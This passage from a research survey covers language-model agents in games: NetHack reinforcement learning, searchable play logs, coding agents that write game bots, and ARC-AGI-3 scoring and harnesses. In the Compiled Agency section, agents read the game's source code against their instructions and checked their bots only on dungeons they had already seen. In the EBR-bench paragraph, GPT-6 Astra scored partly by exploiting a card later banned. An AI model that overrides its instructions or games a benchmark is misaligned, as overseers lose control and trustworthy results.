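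Skills also shorten the horizon. PPO learned from stretches of 16 decisions at a time. An agent can explore a level, fight and descend with 16 skills, but may not cross a room with 16 key presses. The comparison was therefore not entirely equal, because all agents received the same number of updates but those with skills saw much more of the game in each one.

Imitation learning gave RL a better start, as it had in earlier NetHack work. The researchers recorded 1,024 games played with skills by a larger model, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, and trained the two small models, Llama and Qwen, to copy them. This alone raised the small models to about 3.5% progression. PPO then took Llama to 4.46% and Qwen to 5.25%. Qwen's final score was 1,016 points, compared with 868 for Hambro and colleagues' RL agent, which had no pretraining but far more play, under different conditions. The hand-written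 AutoAscend averages around ten times Qwen's score.

### Why rewards become sparse again

RL on a pretrained language model avoids the problem of rare rewards only while the tasks are short, even though the model does not need to learn that stairs lead down or that food prevents starvation. Zhang describes how the problem returned in two stages.

Researchers trained language models to solve mathematics and programming problems, with a reward for a correct final answer. Answers range from about 500 tokens for an easy problem to more than 30,000 for a hard one. The models get many problems right before training, so they earn rewards often, and the difficulty is working out which part of a long answer made it correct.

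In the second, the models act in an environment such as a website, a code repository or a game. In one software repair set-up, agents took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task and received a reward only at the end. The training method has to identify which turn decided the outcome, and then which words within that turn did.

When a language model answers a mathematics problem, the problem and the text so far contain everything that matters for the next word. A trainer can therefore cut the answer at any point, let the model continue in several different ways and see how often it succeeds. This doesn't work from the text alone in long tasks like NetHack, where the text leaves out monsters in the dark, the true identity of a potion and the random numbers the game will draw next.

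Zhang states precisely what a fair test of one decision requires. Let *z* be the complete state of the game before the decision, *a* the action the agent took and *a*′ an alternative. The credit for the decision is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R \mid z, a\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[R \mid z, a'\bigr]$$

where *R* is the reward at the end, and the agent plays on in the same way after either action. If the trainer can restore *z* exactly, it can play out both branches many times, and the average difference is an unbiased estimate of the credit. GORP, the simple algorithm that opens combination locks step by step, works on the same principle. In NetHack this means finishing a whole game, perhaps thousands of steps long, for every branch of every decision the trainer wants to judge. If nearly every branch ends in death without a reward, the two averages are the same and the estimate teaches nothing.

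Unless the game state is restored, records of play may not show whether an action helped or hurt. For example, a log might contain many games in which the hero came to a fork, took each of two tunnels half the time, and always survived. The hero chose each time because of something the log leaves out, such as a noise. The left tunnel might always be safe and the right one safe only on the occasions when the hero took it, or the reverse. Both cases produce the same log, so no method that uses only the log can tell which tunnel is safer.

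Zhang examined 42 credit-assignment methods in detail and found that 32 address the lack of any reliable check on intermediate steps. Only 10 deal with hidden information, one of NetHack's main difficulties.

The CodeHack runs rewarded the agent for every change in score instead of only at the end. That gave PPO something to learn from, but it also brought back the weaknesses of using the score as a reward.

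### A log that the model can search

A language model can also learn from a death without any change to its weights, by reading a record of the game. But a long game runs to thousands of screens, far more than the 16 observations in BALROG's standard prompt and often more than fit in a model's context window.

The usual remedy is to have the model write notes or summaries. These are short, but the model has to choose what to keep before it is clear what will matter. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead has the harness save everything. After each action, the harness adds the model's plan, the action and the new screen to a text file. The model searches this file with command-line tools or writes short Python programs to extract what it needs, such as the position of every staircase it has seen or how its health changed during a fight, and never reads the whole file.

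This works because current models are good at programming. Fox and colleagues compared coding agents, language models that can run commands and edit files, with and without the log. Agents without the log could still write their own notes and programs. In NetHack, each agent could submit up to 30 key presses at once. The harness stopped the sequence if the hero took damage or changed level, if a new monster appeared, or if one key press took several turns.

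Agents played in "lifetimes" of five games in a row, with up to 20,000 key presses per game, and the log carried over from one game to the next. GPT-5.6, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex, played ten lifetimes with the log and ten without it. Kimi K3 played 15 of each with a much simpler harness.

| | GPT-5.6 without log | GPT-5.6 with log | Kimi K3 without log | Kimi K3 with log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
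| Best progression in five games, averaged over lifetimes | 13.5% | 24.5% | 5.1% | 11.3% |

The log made only a modest difference in the first game of a lifetime, when it contained nothing from earlier games. The difference grew with each further game. Several lifetimes with the log began with one or two games below 5% and later reached 20 to 40%, while most lifetimes without it stayed near the bottom.

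The most important caveat is that all five games of a lifetime used the same seed, the number that determines the game's random choices, and the prompt told the agent so. The hero therefore started each game in the same place, and a log from the first game could show where the stairs were. Deeper levels may still have differed, because NetHack normally builds a level only when the hero first arrives. In ordinary play, and in BALROG's standard test, the agent cannot count on seeing any level again. The experiment shows that the log helps a model do better at a game it has already played, but not how much of the improvement comes from general lessons about NetHack, such as when to run from a troll, and how much from knowledge of one dungeon.

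An agent's best score over several games is usually higher than its average score, even if it learns nothing between games. Suppose an agent has a one-in-five chance of scoring 20% in each game and otherwise scores 2%. Its average score is 5.6%, but its best score in five games is 14.1% on average. Comparing agents with and without the log is fair in this respect because both had five attempts, but comparing records from different projects is not, because the number of attempts can differ.

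Those records have risen quickly. BRAID, an agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5, reached 6.96%. Fox and colleagues report the later records, including those of Glyphbox, a NetHack harness that can find paths and explore automatically. The table shows how many games each figure is based on.

| Agent | Progression | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 2024 | 1.57% | average of 5 games |
| Qwen 3.5 with skills, after imitation and RL | 5.25% | average over 3 training runs |
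| GPT-5.2 with Glyphbox | 12.56% | best of 37 games |
| GPT-6 Astra on BALROG's leaderboard | 20.61% | best of 5 games |
| GPT-5.6 with the log, first game only | 25.66% | best of 10 games |
| Kimi K3 with the log | 37.9% | best of 75 games, with repeated seeds |
| GPT-5.6 with the log | 40.8% | best of 50 games, with repeated seeds |

GPT-6 Astra's result is impressive for only five independent attempts. GPT-5.6 had ten first games in which to reach 25.66%, and the 40.8% came from a lifetime in which the agent could look up its earlier games. By BALROG's measure, about two in five people who get as far as the 40.8% game go on to win, but no language model in these tests has won.

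The prompt in the PRO-LONG experiments also contained advice on avoiding the mistakes covered by BALROG's questionnaire. The advice was never to take the stairs up from level 1, to eat only fresh or safe corpses, and to remember that prayer works only occasionally. Both groups received this advice, so it does not explain the effect of the log, but it may explain part of the gain over earlier results. The models' progress since 2024 probably accounts for much of the rest.

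Fox and colleagues also tested the log on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, where it improved results as well.

### Models that write the bot

All these agents consult the language model throughout a game. The model can instead write a program that plays on its own, as the developers of AutoAscend did by hand. *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) tested how well coding agents do this. Each agent received a description of a game, a way to send actions and read the results, and an empty file, but no example program. It could play as often as it liked and was not told how much time it had. When it stopped, the researchers ran the finished program, without further help from the model, on versions of the game that the agent had not seen.

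One of the games was a small roguelike that the researchers had written and never published, so no model could have learned it from a guide. The final test had 80 dungeons.

| Model that wrote the bot | Share of test dungeons its bots cleared |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% |

When a model had to write the program in one go, the best average was 27%. Letting models practice in the game added between 10 and 78 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra needed about an hour or less per session, at a cost of about $15, and the finished program plays without model calls. CodeHack's agents needed model calls in every game.

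Such an agent assigns credit in a way that PPO cannot. In a session on the strategy game Civilization, five newly built groups of settlers disappeared one after another. The agent blamed enemy attacks and twice added escorts, but this didn't help. It then found a line in the game's log showing that the settlers had disbanded for lack of food. It changed the rule for building settlers and checked on the same map that a new group survived. An RL agent would have needed enough games with and without spare food for the difference to show up in the reward.

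Careful diagnosis did not guarantee a good bot. The Civilization program with the repaired rule won only 2 of its 16 test games. Another Civilization session lasted about 190 hours and played some 300 versions of its program, but the final version won none of its 16 games. Two other sessions under the same conditions produced programs that won 12 and 16 games.

A game that is too hard still gives a coding agent too little useful feedback. Against the hardest built-in opponent in the strategy game StarCraft II, which has unfair advantages, every program that Claude Fable 5 wrote lost every test game. Programs by GPT-6 Astra won 16, 5 and 12 games out of 16. Agents also tested their final versions poorly. In 65 of the 91 roguelike sessions that the agent itself ended, its last check used only dungeons it had already tried. Agents read the game's source code in 30 of 292 trials, although the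 instructions discouraged it. They did no better on the test in those trials.

It is uncertain how far these results would carry over to NetHack. The private roguelike is far smaller than NetHack, and a trial of it takes seconds. But NetHack has a large body of written strategy, and BotHack, a program of fixed rules, won the game in 2015.

Hand-written bots also remain strong in Rogue, the 1980s game that gave roguelikes their name. *Leaderboard*, an experimental web page, compares players by the most gold they collected in five ten-minute games. Rog-O-Matic, a hand-written bot slightly better than human experts, collected 923 pieces, while the best language model listed, DeepSeek V4 Flash, collected 23. The page covers only small models, and the time limit favours bots that can make many moves in the time a language model takes to choose one.

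## ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games without instructions

A language model that plays NetHack, Zork I or Pokémon Red well may be relying on published guides. The unpublished roguelike and the home-made text adventure avoid this problem, but each is one small game. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games that come without instructions, and its makers keep 110 of them private, so no model can have read a guide to those.

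### Grids with hidden rules

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs yearly contests for AI systems that solve unfamiliar puzzles, released the games in March 2026 and describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The player learns from the prompt that this is a game and that the goal is to win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning.

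The games contain no letters, numbers, pictures of real objects or conventions such as green for "go". Players can rely only on very general ideas, such as that objects persist and collide, that shapes can rotate, and that some things on the screen pursue goals. The games resemble the version of Dubey and colleagues' platform game that replaced every object with a plain coloured block.

Each game has at least six levels, which build on one another. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) describe a public game called ls20. On the first level, the player carries a symbol around a map and has to change the symbol's shape before the exit opens. The second level adds refills for a limited supply of steps, the third adds colour, and a later one shows only part of the map.

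Finishing a level is the only reward. The designers ran programs that pressed buttons at random for a million steps and required that they finish no level after the first, which serves as a tutorial. They also required that random play solve a level at most once in 10,000 attempts. If an attempt lasts 100 actions, that is at most one reward per million actions on average.

### Scoring by the number of actions

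A program that tries everything would eventually finish many levels, so the score depends on how many actions the player uses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* compares the agent's number of actions on a level, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\;\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

If the baseline for a level is 10 actions, an agent that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. An agent that takes 9 or fewer gets the maximum of 115%, which can offset a lower score on another level. The official test stops a model after about five times the human number of actions, so slower solutions earn no credit.

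A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. In a five-level game, an agent might match people on levels 1 and 2, take twice as many actions on level 3 and five times as many on level 4, and fail level 5. It would score (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 0.16)/15, or about 26%. The score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 10/15 here.

The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. The players were members of the public who played each game once, in person, with no more information than the models get. ARC Prize first used the second-best player's count, but its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one lucky early choice could then distort the scores.

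The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two people finished each one. In its records of the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) reached the end. All ten players finished the easiest game, and 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest. An AI system that scores 100% therefore does better than a typical person would across the whole set.

### What search and reinforcement learning achieved

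In summer 2025 the foundation held a contest on six preview games, three of them hidden from the entrants. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the winner was StochasticGoose, an RL agent from Tufa Labs. It scored 12.58% under an early version of the efficiency score and completed 18 levels in 255,964 actions.

StochasticGoose trained a small network to predict which actions would change the screen and favoured those, so it could learn without waiting for the rare reward. In one game it clicked nearly 350 times without effect before it learned which parts of the screen responded. Screen changes served as a substitute reward, similar to an exploration bonus. Both work because an action that does nothing is rarely part of a solution.

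Rudakov and colleagues' program records every screen it has seen and every action it has tried on each, then goes to the nearest screen with an untried action. It uses no learning. The same strategy opens the clicking combination lock quickly, and it works here because these games are deterministic. With up to 96,000 steps per game, the program solved a median of 30 of the 52 preview levels. It got stuck on levels with very many possible screens, including the third and later levels of ls20.

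The best entry with a language model completed 5 levels, used 11,890 actions and scored 8.04%. The search program in second place completed 13 levels but used 109,108 actions and scored lower. ARC Prize concluded that some preview games were too easy to solve by random search, and it designed the full set to resist random search.

### From below 1% to 99.9%

Language models did very badly on the full set at first. In March 2026 the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the 55 private games that the foundation uses to test commercial models, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. Scores rose quickly over the summer, to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5.

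In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's results in two harnesses. The standard harness carries the model's visible reply over to the next turn, but not its private reasoning. The second, called the provider adapter, also keeps the private reasoning and condenses the history when it grows too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between turns |
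|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

GPT-6 Astra did almost equally well at every level of effort when its reasoning was kept between moves. Even the longest deliberation before each move could not make up for losing that reasoning. The model could evidently work out the rules of these games, and many of its failures in the standard harness came from losing track of what it had already worked out. Language models had similar trouble in long text adventures.

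OpenAI had seen the same effect with its previous model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of the game cd82 once the harness kept the model's reasoning and condensed its history. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

The standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, so 62.7% is the figure to compare with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement compares 99.9% with that 30.2%, which makes the gap look larger than it is. But the 99.9% better reflects what the model can do, because the added settings contain no help with the games and human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago.

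With its reasoning kept, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempt. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with the provider adapter by December.

### Notes in a private shorthand

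When GPT-6 Astra had to choose what to keep from one turn to the next, it wrote compact notes. In a game about extending and retracting coloured bars, it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. Another note, "rotate=(49,18)", gave the grid position of the button that turns a mechanism. In a game about carrying things, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" recorded the player's position, that it held nothing, and which way it faced.

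Such notes record what each control does and which steps of the plan remain, information the current screen may not show. ARC Prize had seen other models write similar notes, but GPT-6 Astra's were more precise.

### Logs, and programs that simulate the game

A harness can also store the history outside the model. Fox and colleagues tested their searchable log of every screen and action on the 25 public games. Coding agents with the log scored an average of 18.0 percentage points higher than the same agents without it. The researchers then gave GPT-5.5 the log with different sets of tools.

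| What the agent could do | Score |
|---|---|
| Read files | 23.1% |
| Also search them for text | 27.2% |
| Also run Python programs | 38.3% |
| Also write and edit files | 41.2% |
| All tools, but no log | 24.0% |

An agent that could only read the log did no better than one that had every tool but no log. The largest gain came from Python, which let the agent compute things from the history. The log helped little in games where the screen shows nearly everything that matters. It helped more in games such as g50t, where players can rewind to create a ghost that repeats their earlier path, and then have to plan around moves that are no longer visible.

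Some agents go further and write a program that imitates the game. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, had a coding agent write a Python model of each game, check it against past observations, simplify it and plan with it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built a harness around a similar cycle:

1. The language model writes a program that predicts the next screen from the current one and an action.
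2. The harness replays all recorded actions through the program and reports every wrong prediction.
3. A search algorithm looks for a winning sequence of actions inside the program, which costs no actions in the game.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as the game departs from the prediction.

This raised Claude Fable 5's score on the public games from 58.7% with an ordinary coding harness to 99.2%. Zeng and colleagues then tested the system with parts removed, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games that take people the most actions.

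| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 72.9% |
| No check against past actions | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| Rules written in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No stopping at a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

Individual games show what each part of the system does. On level 5 of ls20, the version without search had a program that correctly predicted all 252 recorded moves, but the model planned its route by hand and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the complete system. Without the stopping rule, the agent assumed that it could use a refuelling station twice. The result of the first action in its plan contradicted this, but the agent played the remaining 42 actions and ran out of energy.

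A simulator helps with rare rewards because the agent learns from every move, whether or not a reward follows, as with DreamerV3's world model. It also helps with long horizons because the agent can try out long sequences of moves without risk, as AlphaZero does in chess, though unlike AlphaZero it first has to discover the rules. Because the simulator is a program, it also applies the same rules throughout a plan.

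Simulators also have drawbacks. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) points out that maintaining one takes reasoning time and memory, and that a wrong one can mislead the agent. The paper suggests that a capable agent may do as well with a plain-text hypothesis and small throwaway programs. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% supports this, since the foundation's harness gave it no tools for running code.

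Weaker models can also do well if they keep good records in files. In the foundation's 2026 contest, entries had to run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard, using an openly available model that kept confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. The system had no learned exploration policy and trained no weights on the test games, though one submission used weights that RL had improved beforehand. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs, which had won the preview with RL, won this contest with 72.56%.

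### Hundreds of actions against millions of steps

The human baselines for all 183 public levels add up to 17,135 actions, or about 94 per level. Claude Fable 5 with Schema finished the same levels in 9,835 actions. StochasticGoose, which had the best RL result in the contest, needed about 14,000 actions for each preview level it completed. DreamerV3 played 100 million steps in each of its Minecraft runs, about 10,000 times as many as Schema used for 25 games. The games differ too much for an exact comparison, but those differences can't explain such a large gap.

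Ordinary RL is unsuited to the official test, because a method that learns only from finished levels would usually receive no reward within the budget of about 470 actions per level, which is five times the average baseline.

The language models did much of their learning beforehand. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra with both pretraining and RL, so RL contributed to the result, but that RL used other tasks and isn't included in the action count. The models also start with general ideas about what objects in games mean and what counts as progress. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) argues that these ideas make it possible to play well within a few hundred actions. But if the ideas are wrong, each further action can reinforce the mistake. Prior ideas misled people in the same way in the princess game of Dubey and colleagues.

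### How far the result reaches

Remembered walkthroughs can't explain GPT-6 Astra's score on private games, but the score could reflect practice on similar puzzles. The model's training data run to April 2026, a month after the public games appeared, and a company could generate many similar games for training. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with its earlier benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 used those benchmarks' numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned it.

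Scores on the public games are weaker evidence, because the developers of a harness can study those games. In one early test, a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. Fox and colleagues also note that Schema's published results use the better of up to two attempts per game. Claude Fable 5's training data end in January 2026, before the full release but after three of the public games went online in July 2025.

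Results are similar on Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, which uses an obscure wilderness board game with little useful advice online. Models get the rulebook, play ten times and keep notes, and only the last two games count. Early models hardly improved with practice. GPT-6 Astra was the first to score above the median person, partly by exploiting one powerful card that Epoch AI later banned. In one version of the test in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more of the 21 objectives when it played ten games than when it played two.

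The ARC-AGI-3 games are still much easier than NetHack in several ways. They are deterministic, so one observation is often enough to establish a rule, and a simulator can be exact. Their goals never change, and a player who fails can restart the level. The human baseline for a public game is about 690 actions, while a NetHack win takes tens of thousands of turns.

MazeBench, released in July 2026, comes closer to that length. It is a three-dimensional world of 256 connected rooms with 100 hidden gems, and players have to discover how its lifts, bridges and ice work. GPT-6 Astra with Schema collected 33 gems in 27,819 actions. It learned in one room how sliding on ice works and used the rule in another almost 25,000 actions later, long after the observations had left its context window. The top 50 human players collected a median of 29 gems, but the best three collected 80 each.
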